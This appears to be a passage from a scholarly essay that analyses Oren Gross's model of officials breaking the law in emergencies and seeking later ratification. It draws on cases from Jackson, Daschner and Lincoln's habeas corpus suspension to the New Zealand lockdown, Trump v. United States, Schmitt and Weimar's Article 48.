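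General Andrew Jackson put New Orleans under martial law while he defended it against the British, and he kept it in force after his victory in January 1815. When Judge Dominick Hall ordered the release of a man Jackson had imprisoned, Jackson arrested the judge. After martial law ended, Hall fined him $1,000 for contempt of court. Jackson paid, and Congress refunded the money 29 years later. Voters had elected him president twice in the meantime, but those elections involved so many other issues that they can hardly count as a verdict on the arrests.

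Gross mentions both men in connection with Walzer's idea of honoring and punishing the same official. Jackson fits this idea better than Little does, because a court punished him within months and his countrymen honored him for the rest of his life. In 1815 he could not have considered a refund that came 29 years later. Having just saved the city, he probably didn't give much weight to the prospect of a $1,000 fine either.

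### A threat of torture in Frankfurt

On September 27, 2002, Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, suffocated an eleven-year-old boy from a banking family and then demanded a million euros for the boy's return. The police watched him collect the ransom and arrested him. He told them that other people were holding the child. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of police, ordered an officer early on October 1 to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain and, if the threat failed, to inflict it. About ten minutes after the threat, Gäfgen told the officer where the body was.

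This is the closest real case to the imaginary ticking bomb, but it differs in two important ways. The boy was already dead, so the threat could not have saved him. And although Gross predicts that investigators in such a case will use torture whatever the law says, Daschner's heads of department, experienced policemen who thought a child might be dying, had repeatedly opposed the measure.

Daschner wrote a note for the police file the same day, explaining that he had believed the boy to be in great danger, if he was still alive, and had ordered the threat only to save him. The pain was to leave no injuries, and a doctor was to supervise. He also wrote that he had told another officer to obtain a "truth serum". The note was unusually frank, but it falls short of the disclosure Gross asks for. Daschner wrote it for a file, not for the public, and the European Court's summary of it includes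 his reasons but no admission that the order was illegal. Prosecutors opened an investigation in January 2003, based on Gäfgen's allegations.

A German court convicted Daschner and the officer in December 2004. The World Socialist Web Site (2005), a left-wing outlet that thought the sentence far too lenient, reported that Daschner received a caution and would have to pay €10,800 only if he came before a court again within a year. The prosecutor had asked for €27,000, and the offense usually carried six months to five years in prison. The ECHR Blog's *Gafgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010) recounts that the judges weighed several mitigating circumstances, above all that the officers had been trying to save a child. The court upheld the prohibition but removed nearly all of the punishment, much as the authorities did with the shipwrecked sailors who ate the cabin boy.

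The European Court's Grand Chamber, its largest panel, thought the punishment too lenient. It accepted that the officers' conduct was not comparable to arbitrary police brutality and classed the threat as inhuman treatment, one step below torture. But it found that "almost token fines" would not deter officials from violating the same right in "future difficult situations", according to a summary in the legal database Lexploria. A minority of the judges replied that the sentence was not a matter for the European Court, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment*.

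The Frankfurt judges considered what punishment Daschner deserved, but the majority in Strasbourg was concerned with whether his sentence would deter other police chiefs. Gross's model must account for both, and in this case they conflict. Countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights can still show mercy to an official who mistreats a prisoner to save a life, but they may not reduce his punishment to almost nothing, no matter how many voters want them to.

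### An unlawful lockdown in New Zealand

In March 2020 the New Zealand government announced that everyone must stay at home to slow the spread of Covid-19. In August three judges ruled on Andrew Borrowdale's challenge to the lockdown. The High Court of New Zealand's press summary, *Andrew Borrowdale v Director-General of Health and Attorney-General* (2020), describes the requirement to stay at home as "justified, but unlawful" for the nine days from March 26 to April 3. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge to legality of lockdown succeeds in New Zealand* (2020) quotes the judges calling the requirement a "necessary, reasonable and proportionate response". But New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act requires the law to provide for such a measure, and for those nine days it did not. Borrowdale's other challenges failed.

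The government had not needed to act outside the law. *Responding to COVID-19*, by the law firm Buddle Findlay, explains that the director-general of health already had the power to order a full lockdown on March 26 but did not exercise it correctly until April 3. The government also did not admit to breaking the law. After the judgment, the attorney-general, David Parker, stressed in a statement published by Scoop that all the formal health orders were lawful and that the lockdown then in force, under a new statute, was unaffected. Nobody went to prison or paid damages, and Parliament had nobody to indemnify. It would be far-fetched to read the outright majority that the governing party won that October as voters' considered opinion on the nine days before the director-general used the power correctly.

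Gross hopes that an official's confession will show that a rule still applies even when there was good reason to break it. In Borrowdale's case the judges showed this within five months, without a confession. Their declaration did little more than embarrass officials. Embarrassment may be enough to make a government that respects its courts check the legal basis of its next order, but it would do little to restrain a government that doesn't, and the model has to deal with both kinds of government.

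### When uncertainty deters

Gross expects officials to hesitate because they cannot be sure of ratification. He also relies on Schauer's observation that American society punishes officials mildly, if at all, for illegal acts that turn out to be justified, and punishes unjustified illegal acts more heavily than mere bad policy. But whether officials can predict the public's verdict is a separate question from whether the public judges well.

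The figures that follow are an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Suppose that an official who breaks the law without ratification suffers a penalty of 100, and let p be his own probability that the threat is real. The public ratifies 90% of justified acts, meaning those taken against a real threat, and 30% of mistaken ones. If the threat is real, he has a 10% chance of the penalty, which costs him 10 on average. If it is not, he has a 70% chance, which costs him 70. His expected penalty is

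10p + 70(1 − p) = 70 − 60p.

An official who is 95% sure of the threat faces an expected penalty of 13, and one who is only 50% sure faces 40. The less certain official therefore has a strong reason to investigate further before acting.

Now suppose that the public ratifies 80% of justified and mistaken acts alike, perhaps because it is grateful for any decisive action. The expected penalty is then 20 whatever p is. The official still cannot tell whether the public will forgive him, but the prospect of punishment no longer deters mistaken acts more than justified ones. To make an official more careful in doubtful cases, the public has to ratify justified acts more often than mistaken ones. The wider the gap between the two rates, the more his expected penalty depends on how confident he is that the threat is real.

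The gap matters most for officials with bad motives, because a conscientious official would hesitate to act on a threat he thought was almost certainly imaginary, even if he faced no punishment. An official with bad motives might expect a political gain worth 25 from a dramatic act, whether or not there is any danger. If the public judges well, he acts only when 70 − 60p is below 25, so he must be more than 75% sure that the threat is real. He always acts if the public is grateful, because 25 is more than 20, even when he thinks the threat is almost certainly imaginary.

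The example also shows why judging by results is harsh. An act counts as mistaken if the threat turns out to be unreal, but an official who is 50% sure that a nuclear bomb is in the city may be right to act. Jefferson's rule, that citizens should judge an official by the danger as it appeared to him, would spare this official. But it requires the public to know what he believed at the time, and he will be tempted to exaggerate how certain he was. Daschner wrote his note after Gäfgen had told the police where the body was. A record made before the act would be much better evidence.

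Judging by the history of indemnities, officials seem to face a lenient public. If early Congresses repaid officers fairly routinely, expected penalties were low, although Congress still decided who was entitled to the money. Gross concedes that today, when someone wins damages from a federal official for violating the Constitution, the government practically always pays. He treats this as a kind of ratification, and says that this nearly automatic practice may deserve criticism but does not undermine the logic of holding officials personally liable. He is right about the logic, but an official who knows that the Treasury will pay has no financial reason to hesitate.

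Even when ratification is certain, officials face delay and legal expense. More than seven years passed between Little's capture of the *Flying Fish* and the act that relieved him. These burdens fall on prudent and reckless officials alike, so they slightly discourage everyone from breaking the law without making them more selective about when to do so. Gross's argument depends on Schauer's observation being accurate, but Gross gives no figures to support it. Any count would have to rely on cases that came to light, which are probably not typical.

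### Secrecy and accomplished facts

An official who keeps quiet may avoid the public's judgment. In the same illustration, suppose that a secret act has a 10% chance of coming out and that the public then imposes the full penalty of 100. The expected penalty for concealment is then 10, slightly less than the 13 that the confident official would expect from confessing and far less than the doubtful official's 40. So the officials with the weakest cases gain the most from silence. To make confession the better choice, the public would have to raise the penalty for concealment above 130 for the confident official and above 400 for the doubtful one. Courts that let Daschner off with a suspended fine seem unlikely to go that far.

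The best answer to this is that large operations are hard to hide. If the chance of exposure is 50%, concealment carries an expected loss of 50, and confession is the better choice for both officials even without an extra penalty. Daschner's department heads knew about his order, as did the officer who carried it out and Gäfgen, who had a lawyer. Gross could fairly say that in cases like this candor is also prudent. This answer does not apply to acts known only to a few loyal people, and the risk of exposure gives an unscrupulous official a reason to make sure the prisoner never talks to a lawyer.

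An official who admits breaking the law can still leave the public little to decide, because once he has fought the battle or raised the army, refusing to approve it changes only what happens to him. *Legality and Morality in International Law* (Westbrook 2019) applies Gross's model to such a case, treating other governments as the public. In April 2017 the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airfield after the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. Most international lawyers considered the strike illegal, because the Security Council had not authorized it and it was not self-defense. The next day ten states endorsed it at the Security Council, and only Iran, Syria and Russia condemned it as unlawful. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France struck again after another suspected chemical attack. More than thirty states expressed political support, and twelve called the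 strikes unlawful.

Westbrook argues that the supporting governments condoned the strikes without trying to change the law, since nearly all of them avoided the legal question. This is plausible, and their support is a good example of approval that leaves an act illegal. She also argues that the expectation of scrutiny made acting riskier. That is harder to accept, because each of the three attacking governments could veto any Security Council measure against it, and the mild reaction in 2017 can only have made a second strike look less risky. The model also requires the lawbreaker to admit the breach, but Britain asserted that the 2018 strikes were lawful.

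A better remedy is for the legislature to vote separately on whether to accept the result and whether to punish the official. Congress could have paid for an army already in the field but refused to protect the officers who had made illegal arrests. Jefferson's successors could have kept Louisiana and censured him. If legislators took both votes, an official would gain no advantage by finishing before they met. In practice, they seldom want to punish someone whose success they are benefiting from. In some cases, such as a death under interrogation, there is also no result to accept or reject, so they can vote only on the official.

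### Unpopular victims

A majority may approve a wrong because someone else suffers it. The standard American example is the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. McCardle (2022) argues in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures* that Gross's model encourages this by giving a utilitarian answer to the "obvious question" of what to do. By that reasoning, small gains for a large majority can outweigh a heavy loss to an ethnic, religious or political minority.

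McCardle's more original complaint is that no decision is ever final under the model. Gross lets one institution "correct" another, so after a prisoner wins his case, the legislature may still clear the man who abused him. The prisoner may keep the money he won, but McCardle argues that he loses the public and authoritative recognition that the state wronged him, which is the main purpose of a judgment. McCardle would have judges, rather than the public, decide whether an illegal emergency measure was consistent with fundamental constitutional principles.

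Gäfgen was a very unpopular victim. Lutz Oette's organization, Redress, intervened in the case to support the absolute ban. In *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights*, Oette recalls that members of the German public accused Redress of trying to protect a child murderer. If the public had voted on Daschner, it might well have commended him.

Gross has a good reply available, though he does not develop it. Courts can decide what the victim is owed, leaving the public to decide only what happens to the official. The owner of the *Flying Fish*, a foreigner who could not vote in American elections, won his case against Little, an American naval officer. Congress later repaid Little without taking anything from the owner. Gäfgen, too, obtained a ruling from a court that no German majority controls. In both cases the judgment settled whether the official had done wrong, which answers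 most of McCardle's complaint about finality.

Accepting this reply would narrow the model. Gross counts statutes that bar lawsuits as a form of ratification, but the model would have to exclude them because they let the majority forgive an injury done to someone else. The narrower model would also protect some victims better than others. Damages can compensate for the loss of a ship's voyage, but they compensate poorly for torture and are useless to a prisoner who has died.

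### Presidents after *Trump v. United States*

Gross assumed in 2003 that any official who broke the law, including a president, might face criminal charges. In July 2024 the Supreme Court limited that risk for presidents in *Trump v. United States*, which arose from Donald Trump's prosecution over his efforts to overturn the 2020 election. The majority held that a former president is absolutely immune from prosecution for using powers that the Constitution gives to him alone, such as the pardon. For his other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge would not threaten the functions of the executive branch. He has no immunity for unofficial acts. In deciding whether an act was official, courts may not examine his motives or treat the act as unofficial merely because it allegedly broke a general law. *Nixon v. Fitzgerald*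 (1982) had already protected presidents from liability for damages over their official acts.

This seriously affects the model because, if no court can punish the president, the public has no legal penalty to waive, and an act of indemnity would give him nothing he didn't already have. In the illustration, most of the 100 disappears before anyone votes. The remaining penalties are impeachment, which requires two thirds of the Senate to convict, and losing the next election, which does not threaten a president in his second term. He can also promise pardons for federal crimes to the people who carry out his orders.

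A defender of the model can point out that immunity does not make an act lawful. Courts can still declare a president's order illegal, as the New Zealand judges did with the lockdown without punishing anyone, and they can forbid officials to carry it out. The president's subordinates do not share his immunity from prosecution, and the rule in Little's case, that orders cannot legalize a trespass, always concerned subordinates. A president needs many of them for any large operation, and some may refuse if they could go to prison. A pardon does not cover state crimes, and the president may not keep a promise to grant one.

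This restrains officials, but it puts the risk on the wrong people. Captain Little was held liable for following his superiors' misreading of the law, and an officer today could face trial for an act that the president ordered with impunity. Gross wanted the person who decides to break the law to answer for it.

The ruling also discourages candor. The Court extended immunity to the outer limits of a president's official responsibilities, as long as his actions are not "manifestly or palpably beyond" his authority. A president who publicly admitted that he knowingly exceeded his powers, as Jefferson privately did over Louisiana, would give prosecutors an argument that he is not immune, so his best defense is to insist that he had the authority to act.

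## Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus

Gross takes his central question from Lincoln, but Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus only partly fits Gross's model. Lincoln acted without Congress in the spring of 1861, then explained himself to it in July and asked for its approval. In that explanation, he came close to admitting illegality only for enlarging the army and navy, which Congress approved within five weeks. He never admitted that suspending habeas corpus was illegal, and Congress took almost two years to legislate on it.

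### Merryman and the chief justice

After Virginia voted to secede on April 17, 1861, federal troops could reach Washington only through Maryland, where many people sympathized with the South. Ragsdale (2007), in *Ex parte Merryman and Debates on Civil Liberties During the Civil War*, recounts that a mob attacked a Massachusetts regiment in Baltimore on April 19. The governor authorized the destruction of railroad bridges to keep more troops out, and secessionists cut the telegraph lines to the capital. When the state legislature seemed likely to vote on secession, Lincoln told General Winfield Scott to counter any attempt to arm Maryland's citizens against the government. Scott could bombard their cities if necessary and, "in the extremest necessity", suspend habeas corpus. Lincoln apparently considered suspension a graver step than bombardment. Two days later, on April 27, he authorized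 Scott to suspend the writ along the troops' route between Philadelphia and Washington.

At two in the morning on May 25, soldiers took John Merryman, a Maryland planter, from his bed and locked him in Fort McHenry. They suspected him of being an officer in a secessionist militia company, and a grand jury later accused him of helping to destroy six railroad bridges. His lawyers petitioned Roger Taney, the chief justice. Taney had written the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which held that African Americans could not be citizens, and few people considered him impartial. He ordered General George Cadwalader, the fort's commander, to bring Merryman to a courtroom in Baltimore. Cadwalader instead sent a letter saying that the president had authorized him to suspend the writ, and that his instructions were to err, if at all, "on the side of the safety of the country". Taney then sent a marshal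 to seize the general for contempt, but the marshal could not get past the gate.

Taney announced on May 28 that Merryman was entitled to go free, and he filed his written opinion, *Ex parte Merryman*, a few days later. He argued that only Congress could suspend the writ, because the suspension clause is in the article of the Constitution about Congress, no English monarch could suspend the writ without Parliament, and Jefferson had left the question to Congress during the Burr conspiracy. He added that even a valid suspension would not let soldiers arrest a civilian for a crime while the courts were open.

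Taney also wrote that he would simply have pointed to the clause if Cadwalader had refused on his own responsibility. He argued the matter at length because Cadwalader claimed a power that came from the president. This supports Gross's view of precedent, since an officer who admits disobeying a rule gives a judge no reason to reconsider it.

General William Harney came closer to such an admission in Missouri that same month. Ragsdale recounts that a federal judge, Samuel Treat, issued a writ for a captured militia captain. Harney replied that the captain was no longer in his custody, and that the crisis compelled him to observe a "higher law" even if he seemed to violate the forms of the ordinary one. He weakened the admission by also relying on a presidential order. Treat wrote an opinion defending his jurisdiction, and in July the House of Representatives passed a bill to eliminate his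 judgeship, which failed in the Senate. Gross wants representatives to judge the official who set the law aside, but the House took no action against Harney.

Taney never ordered Merryman's release. He wrote in his opinion that a stronger force had resisted his authority, and he sent the opinion to Lincoln. According to the historian Magness, Lincoln essentially ignored him. Merryman got out on $40,000 bail that summer. Prosecutors never tried him and dropped the last charges in 1867.

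### What Lincoln told Congress

Taney complained that nobody had told the courts or the public, "by proclamation or otherwise", that the president claimed this power. Lincoln had given it to Scott in a private order. He explained it publicly in a message on July 4, nearly ten weeks later, after Merryman's case had made it notorious. In that message, he gave different legal justifications for different measures.

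| Measure in spring 1861 | What Lincoln said about its legality | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Calling out 75,000 militia | He believed it "strictly legal" | Approved it on August 6, 1861 |
| Blockading southern ports | He believed it "strictly legal" | Authorized closing the ports in July 1861, but did not name the blockade on August 6 |
| Enlarging the army and navy and calling for three-year volunteers | "Whether strictly legal or not" | Approved it on August 6, 1861 |
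| Suspending habeas corpus | He believed that it violated no law | Passed no statute on it until March 3, 1863 |

Lincoln insisted that suspending the writ of habeas corpus was lawful, and he offered his question about "all the laws but one" as a fallback in case his legal argument failed. He argued that the Constitution specifies when the government may suspend the writ but not who may do it. Because the framers wrote the clause for emergencies, he reasoned, they could not have intended to let a danger run its course until Congress could meet, especially as rebels might prevent it from meeting at all.

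This argument is good for late April 1861, when Washington was nearly cut off. It is weaker for May and June, because Lincoln himself had decided in mid-April that Congress would not meet until July 4. It hardly works after that date, because Congress sat that summer and again from December until the following July, yet Lincoln went on suspending the writ without a statute. On September 24, 1862, he extended the suspension nationwide for people who interfered with enlistment or the draft. Benjamin Curtis, a former justice who had dissented in *Dred Scott*, attacked him for it in a pamphlet that autumn. *The Perils of Executive Power*, an article about Curtis, argues that historians have given too much weight to Lincoln's own defense and to a few well-known cases.

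Lincoln was franker about unauthorized spending. In April 1861 he had the Treasury advance $2 million, which Congress had not appropriated, to three private citizens in New York to pay for military supplies, because he distrusted many of the government's own employees. He told Congress in May 1862, after the House had censured his former secretary of war, Simon Cameron, over army contracts. Lincoln wrote that he and the rest of his cabinet were at least as responsible as Cameron, and that some of the measures that had saved the government were "without any authority of law". This admission is very close to what Gross asks for, but it came thirteen months after the event, when nobody had much reason to punish him.

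### Congress's two statutes

Senator Henry Wilson of Massachusetts introduced a resolution in July 1861 that would have approved Lincoln's measures one by one, including the suspension of habeas corpus. Some senators who supported the war would not endorse the suspension, and the resolution never reached a final vote. On August 6 Congress instead put a general approval into a law that raised soldiers' pay. The law legalized the president's acts, proclamations and orders "respecting the army and navy" and those concerning the militia and volunteers, as if Congress had authorized them beforehand.

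The statute did not mention habeas corpus. The better reading is that it left the suspension question open, because Congress had a text that approved the suspension by name and did not pass it. A sympathetic lawyer could still stretch the statute to cover the suspension, since Lincoln's order to Scott was an order to the army. The statute did ratify the army's enlargement, but it also raised soldiers' pay, so members who opposed the ratification had to vote against higher pay in wartime. The vote therefore does not show how they would have voted on the enlargement alone.

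The Habeas Corpus Suspension Act of March 3, 1863, came twenty-two months after the first order. It provided that the president "is authorized" to suspend the writ during the rebellion whenever he judged that public safety required it. This wording could mean that Congress was granting the power or recognizing one he already had, so members who disagreed on that point could all vote for the act. The act did not declare the earlier suspensions valid.

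The Habeas Corpus Suspension Act of 1863 protected the officers who had carried out the arrests. An order of the president, or one made under his authority, became a defense in any court to a civil or criminal case over a search, arrest or imprisonment during the rebellion. Defendants could move such cases from state to federal courts, and nobody could sue more than two years after the arrest or the passage of the act, whichever was later. In Gross's terms, the act combined indemnity for the past with prior authorization for the future. It also took claims away from people the army had wrongly imprisoned.

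In return, Congress required the secretaries of state and war to give federal judges the names of prisoners in their districts, and allowed a prisoner to go free if a grand jury finished its session without indicting him. Martin Claussen notes in *Arrest, Arbitrary, During the Civil War* that Lincoln nevertheless continued to arrest antiwar protesters.

### The arrests

Nobody knows how many civilians the army arrested. The most common figure, 13,535, comes from the records of the army's commissary general of prisoners. According to *Portals to Hell*, a history of the war's prisons, it covers only the North between February 1862 and April 1865. Smith (1991), in *Lincoln as Pragmatist, or Civil War Constitutional History from "the Bottom Up"*, reviews the research of Mark Neely, the historian who has studied the arrests most closely. Neely counted 864 earlier arrests, made under the secretary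 of state's supervision, which would bring the total to 14,399. He concluded that the true number was higher but can't be established, because many records are missing and officers classified their prisoners inconsistently. Neely (2018), in *Lincoln and the Constitution*, puts it at 15,000 or more. Ragsdale reports that some historians have estimated about twice that.

Most of the prisoners came from the border states or the Confederacy, and Neely found that the great majority had done something other than criticize the war, such as running the blockade, deserting or defrauding the army. His finding counters the charge that Lincoln used the suspension mainly to jail political opponents. But in July 1861 Lincoln had told Congress that his officers had used the power "very sparingly". If Congress had ratified the suspension then, it would have approved a few arrests along a railroad line, and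 Lincoln could have cited that approval as arrests grew into the thousands. Gross's model therefore works better for a finished act than for a policy that is still expanding.

Lincoln was open about the suspension, but the public heard little about some of what his subordinates did in the prisons. By 1864, Neely writes, soldiers were spraying suspected deserters with cold water from hoses to make them confess. One prisoner said this went on for two hours, until his skin broke. British diplomats discovered the practice because some of the victims were British subjects, and the army admitted that its highest-ranking lawyer had prescribed it for certain prisoners. Secretary of State William Seward passed the prison keepers' explanations to the British minister but, as far as Neely could find, did nothing to stop the practice.

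Gross also relies on the public to judge freely, and that became harder in 1863. On May 1 Clement Vallandigham, a former congressman from Ohio, gave a speech attacking the administration. Soldiers arrested him at home after midnight, a military commission convicted him, and the government banished him to the Confederacy. Lincoln defended the arrest in a public letter to Erastus Corning and other protesters in Albany, New York. Neely points out that Lincoln treats complaints about arrests as part of "the enemies' programme" and suggests that even a man who stays silent when others discuss the danger to his government is sure to help the enemy. Neely reads this as a threat to the Democrats, the loyal opposition. Confederate troops were about to invade the North, which helps to explain Lincoln's tone, but citizens cannot easily judge arrests if objecting to them looks like treason.

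Voters re-elected Lincoln in 1864. By then the Democrats were reluctant to make civil liberties their main issue, partly because their candidate, General George McClellan, had helped arrest Maryland legislators in 1861. The election shows that voters wanted Lincoln to finish the war, but it is weak evidence of what they thought of the arrests.

### Three rulings by the Supreme Court

In the *Prize Cases*, decided a week after Congress passed the 1863 act, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the navy had lawfully captured four ships under the blockade before Congress met. Justice Robert Grier's majority opinion gave two grounds. The first was that the president had to resist force with force "without waiting for any special legislative authority". The second was that if the president had needed Congress's approval, the act of August 1861 had supplied it retroactively. Justice Samuel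 Nelson, writing for the dissenters, who included Taney, answered that a capture without constitutional authority was void and that nothing Congress did later could make it valid.

The Supreme Court avoided ruling on the arrests while the war lasted. *Lincoln and Habeas* (2013) treats this as typical of its deference to the other branches in wartime. In October 1864 soldiers arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer, and a military commission sentenced him to hang for conspiring to help the Confederacy. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), all nine justices agreed that he must go free, because the 1863 act required his release once a grand jury had met without indicting him. Five of them also said that Congress could not have authorized a military trial for him while Indiana's courts were open. The Court did not hold that Lincoln had suspended the writ unlawfully. *Civil Liberties, Civil War*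 observes that the ruling has stayed strong in theory, although the government egregiously breached it in both world wars.

After winning in the Supreme Court, Milligan sued the officers who had imprisoned him. The 1863 act, which Congress had passed partly to protect such officers from liability, set a two-year limit on suits. That limit excluded nearly all of his eighteen months in prison, and in 1871 a jury awarded him five dollars.

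The Court upheld that kind of protection in *Mitchell v. Clark* in 1884. A general in St. Louis had ordered tenants to pay their rent to the army because he considered their landlord disloyal, and the landlord later sued them for the rent. The justices held that the two-year limit barred his suit. They called such laws "ordinary acts of indemnity passed by all governments" and said that Congress could validate afterward anything it could have authorized before. Justice Stephen Field dissented. The ruling confirms the legal side of Gross's model, since it allows a legislature to forgive officials and make that forgiveness binding in court.

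### Two readings of what Lincoln did

On one reading, Lincoln knew he might be breaking the law and trusted Congress to ratify what he had done. The evidence is his remark about the army, "whether strictly legal or not", and his admission about the $2 million. He would then have acted much as Jefferson thought an officer should on a great occasion, and Congress could have refused to ratify his actions.

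On the other reading, Lincoln believed that the emergency itself made his acts constitutional. He put this most clearly in an April 4, 1864, letter to Albert Hodges, a Kentucky newspaper editor, explaining why he had freed and armed slaves. He wrote that measures "otherwise unconstitutional" might become lawful if they were indispensable to preserving the nation, and through it the Constitution. He compared this to amputating a limb to save a life. In the letter to Corning, he similarly argued that the Constitution permits measures in a rebellion that it forbids in peacetime, just as a medicine can be good for a sick man and bad for a healthy one.

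The second reading fits the suspension of habeas corpus better. From July 1861 onward, Lincoln maintained that he had the power to suspend it. He used that power while Congress was in session, and he invited Congress to legislate but did not ask it to forgive him. The first reading fits his spending and, less exactly, his enlargement of the army. Even there, he half admitted only to having acted before Congress did.

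The readings also imply different precedents. If Lincoln broke the law and Congress ratified it, a later president who wants to do the same has no legal authority to cite and must take the same risk and ask for the same forgiveness. If necessity made the acts lawful, any president who believes the nation is in danger may cite Lincoln and need not ask anyone for forgiveness.

Later presidents have behaved as the first reading predicts on habeas corpus, and every suspension since 1863 has rested on a statute. But Lincoln never admitted that his suspension was illegal, so such an admission cannot explain their restraint. A better explanation is that Congress eventually legislated and most lawyers came to agree with Taney.

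The record on presidential power in general fits the second reading. When Richard Nixon was asked in a 1977 interview about illegal surveillance and burglaries against his opponents, he quoted the letter to Hodges almost word for word to argue that a president can make such acts lawful. After the attacks of 2001, the History News Network's *What Was Lincoln's Record on Civil Liberties?* reported that supporters of George W. Bush were citing Lincoln to defend indefinite detention and military tribunals. Government lawyers cited the *Prize Cases* for the president's power to use force without Congress, and emphasized Grier's first argument more than his second. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, said that the president could decide whether to suspend habeas corpus. Senator Maggie Hassan answered that even Lincoln had obtained retroactive approval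 from Congress.

Lincoln claimed that he had acted legally, and later presidents could cite that claim. Gross can fairly say that he warned about this. Nixon could not have used Lincoln's letter to Hodges as he did if Lincoln had written that he had broken the Constitution and hoped the country would forgive him.

But acts that Congress had ratified, and even acts that officials had admitted were illegal, also became precedents. When the Court ruled against President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, Chief Justice Fred Vinson's dissent cited Lincoln's measures in support of Truman, including his summoning and paying troops without an appropriation. Vinson treated Congress's later approval as a sign that the measures had been valid. Lincoln had also relied on an earlier emergency. In the letter to Corning, he defended the military arrest of a politician by citing General Jackson's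 arrest of the judge in New Orleans and Congress's refund of Jackson's fine two decades before the letter. He argued that neither had done habeas corpus any lasting harm. Congress had meant the refund as a kindness to an old general.

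## Schmitt's state of exception and the charge that Gross repeats it

In a 1921 study of dictatorship, Carl Schmitt used Lincoln in the Civil War as an example of a dictator who sets the law aside to save the constitution. A year later, *Political Theology* (Schmitt, 1922) gave a more radical account of emergencies, in which the ruler answers to nobody. Gross accepts part of that account. His critics say that he accepts too much, and that his model gives officials the same unlimited power under a more attractive name. Schmitt's later career makes the accusation damaging. A leading jurist of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, he joined the Nazi Party in May 1933 and became president of the National Socialist Jurists Association that November.

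### Schmitt's argument

Schmitt begins by claiming that legal rules work only in roughly normal conditions. A law against trespass, for example, assumes recognized owners, working courts and police who obey orders. "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos," he writes. Somebody therefore has to create or preserve normal conditions, and to judge whether they exist.

He then argues that no rule can describe the exception in advance. By an exception he means a case of extreme peril, such as a danger to the state's existence, in which the authority to respond is in principle unlimited and the whole legal order may be suspended. A riot or an emergency decree is not enough. Legislators can't foresee the details of the danger or what will remove it, so a constitution can at most indicate who may act.

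From this Schmitt draws his definition: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The sovereign decides both whether there is an extreme emergency and what to do about it. Schmitt credits the idea to the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin. Bodin thought that a prince who had to consult a senate or the people before suspending a law would have to let his subjects dispense with him. Power would then pass back and forth between prince and people, which Bodin considered absurd.

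The claim about normal conditions is true, but conditions can be abnormal to different degrees. In May 1861, during a rebellion and with soldiers guarding the railroads, Taney could still hold a hearing in Baltimore and write an opinion. The claim about foresight is also sound, within limits. Schmitt's conclusion is weaker. He shows that a decision about an emergency can't be derived entirely from a rule, and he infers that whoever makes it must have the final word. But a doctor's diagnosis can't be derived entirely from a textbook either, and a medical board can still find it negligent.

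Schmitt admits that time limits, mutual controls and lists of permitted measures would make the question of sovereignty less significant, but he denies that they would eliminate it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he believed that no legal order could function without a sovereign authority. The American Civil War is a difficult case for him because the legal order survived even though it is hard to say who was sovereign in his sense. Lincoln acted first, Congress approved some of his measures and passed over others, and the Supreme Court freed Milligan after the war.

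### Two kinds of dictatorship

In the 1921 book Schmitt distinguished two kinds of dictator. A commissarial dictator suspends parts of the constitution to restore the conditions in which it can work, as the Roman dictator did during a short term of office. A sovereign dictator uses the crisis to abolish the constitution and make way for a new one. Schmitt admired the Roman institution, but scholars disagree about whether he abandoned it a year later. The political theorist John McCormick argues that he moved from defending the commissarial type to embracing the sovereign one, while Loevy, in *An Introduction to the Theory of Crisis Containment*, thinks he was showing that a purely commissarial solution had become impossible in a modern state.

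The distinction depends on someone other than the dictator giving the commission and having the power to end it. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter made this a condition of what he called constitutional dictatorship, writing that the person who will hold the power must never be the one who decides to create it. Yet he named Lincoln, who appointed himself, the greatest of constitutional dictators. In *The Constitution of Law*, the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus uses this inconsistency to argue that such a dictatorship rests on little more than the hope that the dictator means well. Gross's official also appoints himself. People he does not control must later test his claim to be restoring the legal order rather than replacing it.

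### Article 48

Germany's 1919 constitution gave Schmitt's theory a practical test. Article 48 let the president take "necessary measures", using the army if he had to, when public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. For this purpose he could temporarily suspend seven listed rights, including personal liberty, free expression, assembly and property. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could demand at any time that he end the measures.

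Most constitutional lawyers thought the president could not override any article outside the list. Schmitt argued instead that the list restricted only which basic rights the president could suspend and did not limit the other necessary measures he could take. He pointed out that different committees had drafted the two sentences. In *Political Theology* he wrote that the article controlled when the president could act but gave him unlimited power once he did.

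In 1930, presidential decrees began to replace legislation. By the usual count, President Paul von Hindenburg issued five emergency decrees in 1930, forty-four in 1931 and sixty or more in 1932. Over the same years, the number of laws the Reichstag passed fell from ninety-eight to thirty-four and then to five.

Many of the decrees dealt with budgets, taxes and wages. The political scientist William Scheuerman describes Schmitt as probably the first major theorist to identify this "economic-financial state of emergency". Gross sets economic crises aside as less urgent, but one led to rule by decree in Germany because the Reichstag could not form a majority.

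The Reichstag's check on emergency decrees failed the first time it mattered. In July 1930 the Reichstag refused to pass Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget measures, and Hindenburg enacted them by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decrees, Hindenburg dissolved it the same day and soon reissued them. In the election that September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

Two years later the federal government used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. Schmitt defended the removal in court. Dyzenhaus (1997), in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, uses the case to compare Schmitt with two rival jurists, Hans Kelsen and Hermann Heller. The court ruled that the president could temporarily transfer Prussia's executive powers, including control of the police, to a federal commissioner, but that the ousted ministers could still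 represent Prussia in the upper house of parliament.

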